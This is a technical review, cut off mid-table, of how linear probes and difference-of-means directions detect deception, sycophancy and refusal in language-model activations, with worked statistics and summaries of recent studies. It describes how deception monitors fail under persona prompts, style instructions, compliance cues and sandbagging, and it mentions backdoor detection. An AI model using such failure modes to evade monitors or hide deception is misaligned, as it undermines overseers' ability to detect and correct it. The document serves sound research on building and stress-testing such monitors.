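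Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 standard datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes tended to do better when examples were few, and logistic regression tended to overtake it as examples were added. In a few cases, mostly very small datasets, logistic regression never caught up. When many planes separated the training data, Ng and Jordan picked one at random, whereas real training tends to find one with a wide margin or small weights. This probably made logistic regression look worse than a modern probe would. They also left regularization out of the analysis.

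The generative method learns faster than logistic regression because it ignores correlations between coordinates. Efron (1975) analyzed a version that estimates a full covariance matrix and found only a small advantage over logistic regression. Ng and Jordan point out that such a matrix has no inverse until the number of examples is roughly as large as the number of coordinates, so this version can't learn much faster than logistic regression.

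*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares two classifiers on two normally distributed classes with the same covariance. Fisher's discriminant uses the full estimated covariance, while the "independence rule" keeps only the variances. If the number of coordinates grows faster than the number of examples, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule rises to 50%, which is chance, even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. Fisher's rule fails because the estimated covariance covers only the small subspace that the training examples span. With 100 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, a random subspace of that size contains on average 4.8% of the squared length of the true difference between the class means.

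For the independence rule, the number of examples only has to grow faster than $\log p$. Its worst-case error then approaches at most

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{K}}{1+K}\,c\right)$$

where $c$ is the separation $d'$ that the best possible direction would achieve. $K$ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest, after standardizing the coordinates. If $c$ is 3, the best possible error is 6.7%, while the bound is 19% for $K = 10$ and 30% for $K = 30$. Bickel and Levina estimated a $K$ of about 30 for a set of leukaemia gene measurements, on which the independence rule did much better than Fisher's.

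Several of these assumptions fail for activations. Anything that moves many coordinates together, such as the topic or language of a text, can make $K$ very large. In Bickel and Levina's example, every pair of coordinates has the same correlation. If that correlation is just 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, $K$ is about 456 and the bound in the case above is 44%. They also assume that the class means get smaller at a known rate from the first coordinate to the last, which lets them shrink the noisiest estimates, but the coordinates of an activation have no such order. Training examples that come from one template are also not independent draws, so 500 statements about cities may be only as useful as a much smaller number of varied ones.

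In their paper on annealed independence rules, Fan and Fan showed that the independence rule can do no better than guessing when it uses every feature, because errors in the estimated class averages accumulate across features.

### How quickly a difference of means becomes accurate

An invented example shows how large this accumulated error can be. The true class averages are 5 apart, and each of the 4,096 dimensions has independent noise with variance 1.

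1. Averaging $n$ examples leaves an error with variance $1/n$ in each dimension. Subtracting two such averages doubles it to $2/n$.
2. Over all dimensions, the expected squared error is $2 \times 4096/n$. For $n = 20$ that is 409.6, compared with a squared gap of only 25.
3. In so many dimensions the error is almost at right angles to the true difference, so the estimated difference has a length of about $\sqrt{25 + 409.6} = 20.8$. Its cosine with the true direction is 5/20.8 = 0.24.
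4. On new examples, the classes lie 5 × 0.24 = 1.2 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, which gives an AUROC of $\Phi(1.2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.80$.

The table repeats the calculation for larger samples, and for noise that occupies only 100 dimensions, including the one that carries the label.

| Examples per class | Cosine, noise in 4,096 dimensions | AUROC | Cosine, noise in 100 dimensions | AUROC |
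|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.999 | 1.00 | above 0.999 |

A direction 76 degrees from the true one can thus still be a passable detector. It looks much better on the training set than it is. The two classes of 20 training examples lie about 21 standard deviations apart along it, because the direction also fits the noise in those examples.

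In the first case, the number of examples needed to keep the same cosine grows in proportion to $p$, not $\log p$. The gap stays at 5 as dimensions are added, and spread evenly, it shifts each coordinate by only 0.08. If the classes instead differed by 0.5 in every coordinate, as Ng and Jordan's assumption allows, 20 examples per class would give a cosine of about 0.85 in any number of dimensions.

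Small samples are usable when the effective dimension is low, meaning that activations vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, because the averages have no error in directions without noise. Even when the noise is uneven across directions, the expected squared error of the difference of means is $2/n$ times the total variance, where $n$ is the number of examples per class. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of the direction estimated by penalized logistic regression also falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of randomly drawn negative examples. Its experiments on images, tables, text and multimodal data agree. The variance of both methods therefore falls at the same rate as data is added, but one method may have a higher variance than the other at a given sample size.

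Concentrated noise can also favour the trained probe. Suppose the total noise is still about 4,096, but 100 directions with a variance of 41 each hold nearly all of it, and the label lies along another direction with a variance of 1. The cosines of the difference of means are the same as in the first case. Its AUROC is much lower, at 0.55 for 20 examples per class, 0.62 for 100 and 0.82 for 1,000, since its errors now point along the noisiest directions. A discriminant has only 101 directions to learn about. For a discriminant estimated in $k$ dimensions, a standard approximation is

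$$d' \approx \frac{25\sqrt{1-k/(2n-2)}}{\sqrt{25+2k/n}}$$

which is 3.4 for $k = 101$ and $n = 100$, an AUROC of 0.99. Sadeghi and Becker's results look more like this case than the first, because a partial covariance correction helped considerably even though they had fewer examples than dimensions.

Writing matched pairs, or collecting more examples of whichever class is easier to collect, can reduce the error without changing the method. If the noise in the two members of a pair has a correlation of 0.9, subtraction cancels nine tenths of the noise variance, and 20 pairs are as good as 200 unmatched examples per class. With 20 deceptive replies and an unlimited number of honest ones, the AUROC in the first case rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and it can't go higher without more deceptive replies. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the positive examples fixed and draw new negatives each time, so their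 variance can shrink to zero while the error from having few positives remains.

### AxBench's comparison on 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods at a single, fairly small sample size of 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. They tested on about 72 other examples per concept, and made some of the negatives harder by using a word related to the concept in a different sense. They chose 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Most of the concepts are topics or features of text, such as references to rental services, rather than behaviours like deception.

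| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |

The two methods' average AUROCs do not differ significantly. In the larger model, the difference of means did better at layer 20 and the trained probe did better at layer 31, so which method appears better can depend on the layer chosen.

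Wu and colleagues then added 3,600 negatives per concept, which reduced positives to about 1% of the test set. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the detector flags). The ranking of methods hardly changed. But they chose each threshold to maximise F1, which is easier than setting one before knowing which texts are positive.

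The tie is only limited evidence about how many examples each method needs. Both methods used every token, and the texts averaged about 120 tokens, so 72 positive examples supplied more than 8,000 activations, though tokens from one text are far from independent. The task was also easy. A classifier that only counted words averaged 0.914, helped by the fact that GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples while the Gemma model wrote the ordinary negatives. Wu and colleagues also kept the probe's weights at a fixed length, trained it for at most 24 passes through the data, and tuned its settings on ten of the concepts, rather than running plain logistic regression to convergence. The difference of means matched the probe without tuning and steered the model better, scoring 0.239 against 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2, although prompting scored 0.894.

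### Learning curves

A direct test for deception, sycophancy or refusal would fit both methods to growing subsets of the same labelled examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) comes close to this design. It sets a trained linear probe beside a score built from the class averages,

$$\cos(a,\bar a^{+})-\cos(a,\bar a^{-})$$

where $a$ is the pooled activation of a text. This score would rank texts exactly as a difference of means does if all activations had the same length and both averages did too. The title gives the main conclusion, that a handful of positive examples can be enough. It is a conclusion about probes in general, and does not rank the two methods.

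Wu and colleagues plotted a learning curve for a third method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. They varied the training set from 6 to 144 examples on ten concepts. Performance levelled off as the set grew, although the trend was less clear for detection in the larger model.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used difference-of-means directions to steer Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. The way a direction converged as examples were added reflected how well the behaviour could be steered, which differed between behaviours. A number of examples that is enough for one behaviour may therefore be too few for another.

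A pilot sample can indicate how fast a new behaviour will converge. Take the difference within each pair and let $a$ be the average cosine between two such differences. If they have similar lengths, the direction from $n$ pairs has a cosine with the true one of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1-a)/(an)}}$$

With 20 pairs, that is 0.83 for $a = 0.1$ and 0.41 for $a = 0.01$. Braun found that this kind of agreement between training differences also predicts how reliably the direction steers the model.

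*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses another check, the cosine between directions estimated from separate halves of the data. Both estimates contain error, so this cosine tends to be lower than each estimate's cosine with the true direction. If the errors are independent, its expected value is the square of that cosine, so a split-half cosine of 0.64 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.8 between each estimate and the true direction.

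The length of the difference is a poor measure of its quality. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrinks as the sample grows, while steering improves. In the invented example, the length of the estimated difference also falls, from 20.8 at 20 examples per class to 10.3 at 100 and 5.8 at 1,000. It approaches the true gap of 5 because larger samples average out more of the noise.

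All of these checks measure random error, which more examples reduce, but they can't detect a direction that tracks the wrong property. In its review of earlier work, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that probes stop improving past some amount of data, while new kinds of data keep helping. It also cites a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that detected backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) using a direction from a single contrasting pair. One pair can be enough when the difference is large and the pair isolates it.

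### Regularization and dimension reduction

With few examples, a penalty or a partial covariance correction is a compromise between ignoring the covariance and estimating all of it. Its strength is hard to choose because examples set aside for tuning can't be used for training. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning on ten concepts and reusing those settings. Sadeghi and Becker's setting of $c = \tau$, which worked well in all three of their models, would need no tuning.

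Unlabelled text can also help, because the discriminant direction stays the same if the overall covariance replaces the within-class covariance, and the overall covariance can be estimated without labels. A builder could estimate it from thousands of ordinary replies and use the few labelled replies for the class averages. This works only if the ordinary replies vary in the same ways as the labelled ones.

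Bickel and Levina propose keeping the covariances between nearby coordinates and setting the rest to zero. That suits time series and images, where neighbours are related, but adjacent coordinates of an activation have no special connection. Principal component analysis is easier to apply, and a probe on the top 100 components has 100 weights to fit instead of 4,096. But those components may leave out the direction that separates deceptive replies from honest ones. In the example with 100 noisy directions, each noisy direction has a variance of 41, while the label direction has a variance of 7.25 even with the gap between the classes included, so keeping the top 100 components would discard it.

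Choosing features by how much they differ between the classes avoids that mistake but can select features that differ only by chance. With 20 examples per class and 4,096 coordinates of pure noise, the largest difference will be about 1.2. A true gap of 5 would stand out if it were concentrated in one coordinate, but the noise would hide it if it were spread evenly across all of them. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a large set of mostly zero features, in an attempt to concentrate such gaps in a few features. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* includes a probe trained only on the autoencoder features that differ most between the classes. In AxBench, the single autoencoder feature that best separated the training examples reached an average AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.695 for the feature whose description matched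 the concept. The difference of means and the trained probe, which both use all the coordinates, scored higher.

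## Spurious features and the choice of training examples

More examples make both the probe direction and the difference-of-means direction more precise, but this doesn't help if the honest and deceptive examples differ in some feature besides deception. Both methods can pick up that feature, and how much each does depends on whether the feature also varies among examples with the same label.

### When the nuisance goes with the label

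In the two-dimensional illustration, formality was unrelated to deception. Now suppose the deceptive replies in the training set are more formal, so that $f$ averages +1 for them and −1 for the honest replies. Everything else stays the same, including the variance of 4 in $f$ within each class.

1. The class averages move to (1.6, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8), so $\Delta\mu = (3.2, 1.6)$. At unit length this is (0.894, 0.447), which lies exactly halfway between the label direction and the nuisance direction and overlaps with each by 0.894.

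2. $\Sigma$ stays the same, because it leaves out differences between the class averages. $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is about (5.57, −3.24), or (0.865, −0.502) at unit length. It overlaps with the label direction by 0.865 but with the nuisance direction by only 0.117.

3. On new data like the training data, the gap between the class averages is twice the sum of the two overlaps. For the difference of means, the gap is 3.58 and the standard deviation 1.86, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. For the trained direction, the gap is 1.96, the standard deviation 0.55 and the AUROC 0.99.

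4. Now reverse the link, so that the honest replies are the formal ones. The nuisance's part of the gap changes sign, and the gap becomes twice the difference between the overlaps. For the difference of means that is zero, and its AUROC falls to 0.50. For the trained direction the gap is still 1.50, and the AUROC only falls to 0.97.

The trained probe survives because formality also varies among the honest replies and among the deceptive ones. That variation reveals how formality appears in the activations, so the probe can subtract most of it. With less variation inside the classes, the correction gets weaker:

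| Variance of formality within each class | Difference of means, same link | Trained direction, same link | Difference of means, link reversed | Trained direction, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, every deceptive reply is equally formal and every honest reply is equally informal, so nothing in the training data separates deception from formality, and both methods give the same direction. Scores on familiar data can't be used to detect this problem, since they are highest in the rows where transfer is worst.

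The value is exactly 0.50 because the chosen numbers make the label and the nuisance shift the averages by the same distance. If $f$ averaged +2 and −2 instead, with a variance of 4, the difference of means would fall to 0.21 when the link is reversed, and the trained direction would score 0.88. A strong nuisance can therefore produce the below-chance scores that recur in transfer tests.

Reversing the link between the nuisance and the label therefore harms the difference of means more than the trained probe, as long as the nuisance varied within the training classes. The trained probe suffers more when the nuisance points in a new direction, as in the earlier version of the example. A feature that is perfectly correlated with the label in training harms both.

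Matched pairs help both methods. If the two replies in each pair are equally formal, average formality is the same in both classes and $\Delta\mu$ returns to (2, 0). On the data with the reversed link, the difference of means then scores 0.67 instead of 0.50, and the trained direction scores 0.99 instead of 0.97. Formality should still vary from pair to pair. If it were the same in every pair, it would still not shift the difference of means, but the trained probe could not learn its correction.

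### Small training sets weaken the trained probe's protection

The figures for the trained direction apply when there is enough data to estimate the within-class covariance. With few examples and little regularization, logistic regression instead approaches the maximum-margin separator, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a probe will use a spurious feature whenever that feature also separates the examples closest to the clean boundary, even if the true feature separates the training data perfectly.

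An invented training set shows why. Its first coordinate is deception and its second is formality. Half of the deceptive examples lie at (1, 1) and half at (4, −1), while the honest examples are split evenly between (−1, −1) and (−4, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies every example correctly with a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally widens the margin to 1.41, so the maximum-margin probe uses formality even though its average is the same in both classes. The difference of means is (5, 0), which gives formality no weight. On new deceptive replies at (1, −1) and honest ones at (−1, 1), the maximum-margin probe scores every reply zero, while the difference of means still ranks them perfectly.

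Half of the examples in this training set break the link between the spurious feature and the label, but the classifier still used the spurious feature because those examples were easy to classify. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses the worse case, where no examples break the link. There too, the maximum-margin classifier puts weight on both the true and the spurious feature, because using both widens the margin.

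### Instruction pairs

Many deception probes are trained on matched pairs in which the reply is identical and only the instruction before it changes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested which choices matter most when building such a probe. In their default pair, they tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one half and a deceptive person in the other, then force it to state the same fact in both, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe is trained mostly on the part of the statement that comes before it is clear whether the statement is true. Because the statement is the same in both halves, any difference between them must come from the instruction.

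They wrote 57 pairs of instructions. Sixteen of the pairs target types of deception from an existing taxonomy, such as white lies, evasion and concealment. Seven are controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, and the other 34 vary the phrasing. They then trained 2,000 logistic regression probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and tokens, and used an analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation in AUROC each choice accounted for. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

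| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how different the options were. The instructions covered many kinds of deception, while the training texts were all factual statements and the three Gemma layers all came from the middle and later part of the network. More varied training texts might well have accounted for a larger share. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. Matched pairs would also produce this result without any such intent, because the two halves of each pair share a statement and changing the instructions changes how they differ.

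The choice of instruction matters because no single pair worked on every dataset. Across ten deception datasets, the default pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the pair that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 deception types for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test labels. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on a dataset in which the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows.

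Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a builder could choose the right pair in advance by generating a test set for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of the test sets but ranked among the top three on only 8. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps in choosing a pair, but this method is far from reliable.

One example from Natarajan and colleagues points to a possible spurious feature. They told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out, and asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe built from instructions about overt lies did not. They suggest that the default probe may respond to the model acting improperly for its role, which here meant telling the truth.

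These experiments used only logistic regression, not a difference of means. The instruction should also dominate a difference-of-means direction, because subtracting the class averages exactly cancels the contribution of the statements both classes share. Bajwa and Poesio used both methods on pairs with identical replies, and their detectors transferred well only where the system prompt again defined deception.

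### Changes of style

Contrasting instructions may also change how a model writes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained logistic regression probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, but likewise did not test a difference of means. The training data were answers to factual questions under an instruction either to answer honestly or to give a false answer. On new answers of the same kind, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then added a second instruction to both prompts, such as to answer like a pirate, a five-year-old or a robot. The average AUROC across eight styles fell to 0.652 (1B), 0.759 (4B), 0.609 (12B) and 0.485 (27B).

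To see whether broader training data would help, Kumar added four of the styles to the training set and tested on the other four. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the new probe averaged 0.983 on the unseen styles, compared with the original 0.485. Most of this gain came with a change of layer, although Kumar attributes the collapse in large models entirely to narrow training data. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. Adding the styles raised that score by 0.062. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the average by 0.063, from 0.916 to 0.979.

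Kumar's data contain a more basic confound. Between 29% and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive still contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probe detected these failed lies about as well as the successful ones. In the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, the AUROC was 0.999 for failed lies and 0.998 for successful ones. The probe must therefore have been detecting the instruction's effect on the model rather than the falsehood of the answer. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the probe's success, because a classifier that only counted words scored about 0.55 on this model's replies and below 0.5 on those of the two largest models.

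Such a probe might help a monitor detect that a model has been told to deceive. It could not show whether the model did deceive, and the experiment gives no evidence about deception that nobody requested.

### Eight earlier probes under role-play

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues published the broadest test of these confounds, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, in September 2026. They gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe, and asked each persona about 100 yes-or-no questions. The models also answered every question as a normal assistant. 8,916 replies remained after checks by Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models, and by a person. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an assistant, even if the model is only playing a part.

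In these data the system prompt gives the label away, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one a persona prompt. So von Klinski and colleagues built a second version, in which they placed both answers after the persona prompt. They also built three tests in which a likely confound points the wrong way:

- For likelihood, the conversation begins with a quiz that awards points for false answers. After many rounds of them, another false answer is much more probable than a true one.
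- For persona belief, the prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- For compliance, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The false answer to 7 + 6 comes as "[11]" and the true one as "(13)".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with higher values meaning that true answers rank above false ones more often. Von Klinski and colleagues count eight earlier probes, treating the two built from plain factual statements as versions of the same probe.

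| Training contrast | Method | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false statement, plain text | Logistic regression | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True or false statement, as a chat reply | Logistic regression | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction | Logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
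| Honest or untruthful instruction | Principal component of paired differences | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Character with or without a reason to lie | Logistic regression | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answer to "Did you lie?" | Logistic regression | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Reply repeats or contradicts facts in the prompt | Logistic regression | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
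| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | Difference of one pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | Difference of one pair | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Statements plus forced-opposite questions (new) | Logistic regression | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes do well with separate prompts, but several do far worse when the prompt is the same. Nearly all of them fail the compliance test because they rank obedient false answers above disobedient true ones, as Natarajan and colleagues suspected in the Boeing example. The one exception scores 0.956 on that test, but it ranks most pairs of answers in the wrong order with separate prompts and nearly every pair in the wrong order on persona belief.

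The study tests both trained probes and differences of activations, but its results don't show which method is better. Each probe has its own training data, and the two simple differences come from a single pair each, so their poor results are weak evidence of how an average over hundreds of examples would perform. The closest comparison is between the two probes built from honest and dishonest instructions, whose data are nearly the same. With a shared prompt, the principal-component direction scored 0.824 and logistic regression 0.438 on Llama, but on Gemma 3 they scored 0.201 and 0.613. The two probes also used different layers.

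The effect of the examples is much clearer. The new probe uses the same method as the chat-format probe in the table's second row, but its training set adds questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. The training set includes both answers to each of these questions, labeled by factual correctness. The true answer disobeys the system prompt and is improbable, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a proxy for truth. With the topics held fixed, adding these questions raised the score on the shared prompt from 0.885 to 0.975 and on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000. In terms of the two-dimensional example, the added questions make compliance vary among both true and false answers.

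Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove exactly the confounds that the three tests check for, so the perfect scores on those tests are less impressive than they look. The better result on the personas is stronger evidence, because the training set contains no personas.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also found that the data mattered more than the type of probe. It compared logistic regression with a difference of means and three other linear or nearly linear methods, using training sets with different kinds of lies. Logistic regression had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.84 at two depths on one test set, and 0.40 and 0.56 on another. A method that repeatedly fits and removes a direction came within 0.02 of each score. The best alternative was only slightly better than logistic regression.

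### On-policy and off-policy text

When von Klinski and colleagues put a true answer after a flat-earther prompt, the answer was off-policy, meaning that the model would not have written it there. This could have caused the probes' failures. To check, they placed both true and false answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the model would not have written the false ones. The average AUROC of the ten probes was 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the persona prompt and 0.778 with separate prompts. Off-policy text alone therefore does not break these probes. It matters more whether the true answer is also the obedient and likely one, as it is after the assistant prompt.

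Off-policy training data are still risky because a model may represent a lie it is made to read differently from one it chooses to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which uses only logistic regression, reports that detectors raise many more false alarms when their training data don't match the data they later score. It replaces off-policy text with lies that the model writes on request and another model filters, so the replacement data aren't strictly on-policy either.

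### Keeping only the components that transfer

Someone who can't collect better training examples could instead restrict the information the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) take this approach in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They note that probes that score well on familiar data can be unreliable elsewhere, citing work by Kirch and colleagues on off-policy training data. They trained logistic regression probes on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an opportunity to lie. After they dropped ambiguous replies, 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones remained. They tested the probes on three other datasets. In two of them, the model has traded on inside information. It writes a report about the trade in one and answers a direct question about it in the other. In the third, called sandbagging, the model deliberately underperforms on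 some tasks.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Average each reply's activations at layer 15, and standardize every coordinate using the role-play data.
2. Find the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations vary most.
3. Choose a subset of these components.
4. Project the role-play activations onto the subset and train a probe there, using only the role-play labels.
5. Apply the same projection and probe to the new dataset.

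The method depends on the third step, choosing the components. Yoo and Skapars first did this with labelled target data. Starting from none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the probe's AUROC on part of the target dataset, and stopped when no component improved it by more than 0.001. They then tested the probe on the part they had set aside. They needed only 8 to 15 components on average. Someone without labelled examples of the new kind of deception couldn't run this search, so Yoo and Skapars treat its result as an upper bound.

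Yoo and Skapars's other method needs no target data. For each component, they took the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and had GPT-5-mini describe how the two groups differed. GPT-5-mini also rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component was likely to be for detecting deception elsewhere, with instructions to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific phrases. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

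| Components used | Insider trading report | Sandbagging | Labelled target data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations, no selection | 0.706 | 0.606 | No |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 | No |
| Chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 | Yes |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on the insider trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. On the direct question about insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance worked much worse than the language model's choice on the two harder datasets.

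The descriptions suggest what went wrong in the ordinary probe. The components it weighted most heavily largely reflected whether a reply opened with an explicit "Yes" or "No" and used stock phrases of denial. Two of the components that the greedy search chose for both harder datasets contrast denying or deflecting, a tactic that can appear in many settings, with giving specific details. The descriptions are a language model's interpretations of a few examples, and Yoo and Skapars did not test them by changing the components inside the model.

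The two-dimensional example with the correlated nuisance shows why the choice can't be made from the training data alone. The main principal component is about (0.75, 0.66), close to the nuisance direction, and the other is (0.66, −0.75). With one component left, both methods give the same ranking.

| Component kept | AUROC, same link | AUROC, link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The one with more variance | 0.89 | 0.44 |
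| The one with less variance | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Someone who chose between the components by their accuracy on familiar data would keep the wrong one. Yoo and Skapars found a similar problem with ranking components by their weight in the role-play probe, because this transferred no better than using all the activations. A builder needs labelled target data or some knowledge of what the components mean to choose well.

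Selection might also help a difference of means, whose AUROC under the reversed link rises from 0.50 to 0.97 in the example. This only requires setting the unselected components of $\Delta\mu$ to zero. However, Yoo and Skapars tested only logistic regression, on one model and one training set.

Kumar's results rule out the direction of greatest variance as the one that encodes deception, but they don't support Kumar's broader conclusion that no single direction does. A probe restricted to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five components scored 0.91 to 0.99. The five-component probe is a logistic regression, so it still scores activations along one direction.

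### How to check a direction

The following checks apply to a trained probe and to a difference of means alike, with small differences in what the results mean.

1. **Compare the suspects across classes.** List the features that might go with the label, such as length, formality, the probability of the reply or obedience to the prompt, and average each one separately for the two classes. If the averages differ, the difference of means has probably absorbed the feature. Equal averages are reassuring for the difference of means but not for a trained probe, which may have learned to subtract a feature that will behave differently in new data.

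2. **Break the suspected link.** Collect honest examples that have the feature and deceptive ones that lack it, and report their AUROC separately from the rest. A score below 0.5 means that the direction follows the feature more than the behaviour. Where deceptive examples are scarce, honest ones can still reveal false alarms. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) wrote honest texts with features that often accompany deception, and the probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues frequently flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation. For refusal, the link to break is the one between refusing a request and the request being harmful.

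3. **Hold the wording fixed.** Score the same reply after two different prompts, so that the reply's wording can't explain a difference. Then score a true and a false reply after the same prompt, so that the prompt can't explain it. A direction that passes only the first test may be reading the instruction, as Kumar's probe did. Directions built from contrasting personas need both tests, since a persona changes the prompt and the style of the reply together.

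4. **Compare with random directions.** A random direction doesn't always score close to 0.5. In the earlier example with class averages 5 apart, a typical one reaches about 0.52 when the noise fills 4,096 dimensions but about 0.64 when it fills only 100. Since a random direction has no positive end, count a score of 0.36 as 0.64. A stricter comparison refits the same method many times after shuffling the training labels. In steering experiments, the random directions should have the same length as the real one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind, measuring how often a difference-of-means direction turns fabricated replies into honest ones and subtracting the rate for random directions.

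A comparison with randomized data is useful only if a real direction could score higher than the randomized data. Kumar took the difference between the honest and deceptive activations in each pair, and tested whether the principal components of these differences had more variance than they would after randomly flipping the differences' signs. None did in any model. But this test would miss even a perfectly consistent deception direction. Flipping the sign of a difference doesn't change its square, so the average squared value along every direction stays the same. If the analysis first subtracts the average difference, as principal component analysis normally does, it removes the direction that all the pairs share from the real data but leaves most of it in the flipped data.

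If a direction fails one of the checks, the best fix is usually to add examples that break the link between the spurious feature and the label in both classes, then refit the direction, as von Klinski and colleagues did with their forced-opposite questions. A maximum-margin probe may ignore the new examples unless some of them are difficult. Passing every check rules out only the features that someone thought to test. On Gemma 4, the probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt.

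## Head-to-head tests on the same model and data

Few studies of deception or sycophancy fit both trained probes and difference-of-means directions to the same examples. Bajwa and Poesio did so on one model for three behaviours, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* did so for several kinds of lie. Neither method was consistently better in either study. The ranking changes with the tokens used to compute the score, the layer and the test set.

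### One model, two methods, three behaviours

Bajwa and Poesio ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its weights compressed to 8-bit precision. They built five detectors each for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes, meaning whether a conversation could have serious real-world consequences. Two of the detectors are differences of means, one computed from the last token of each example and the other from the average over its tokens. Two are logistic regressions on the same inputs. The fifth is a logistic regression with attention pooling, which they trained three times from different starting points before averaging the three scores.

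| Behaviour | Training data | Layer | Test data for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 80% of 306 true statements, each after an honest and a deceptive system prompt | 12 | AI Liar (54 examples), Roleplaying (742) |
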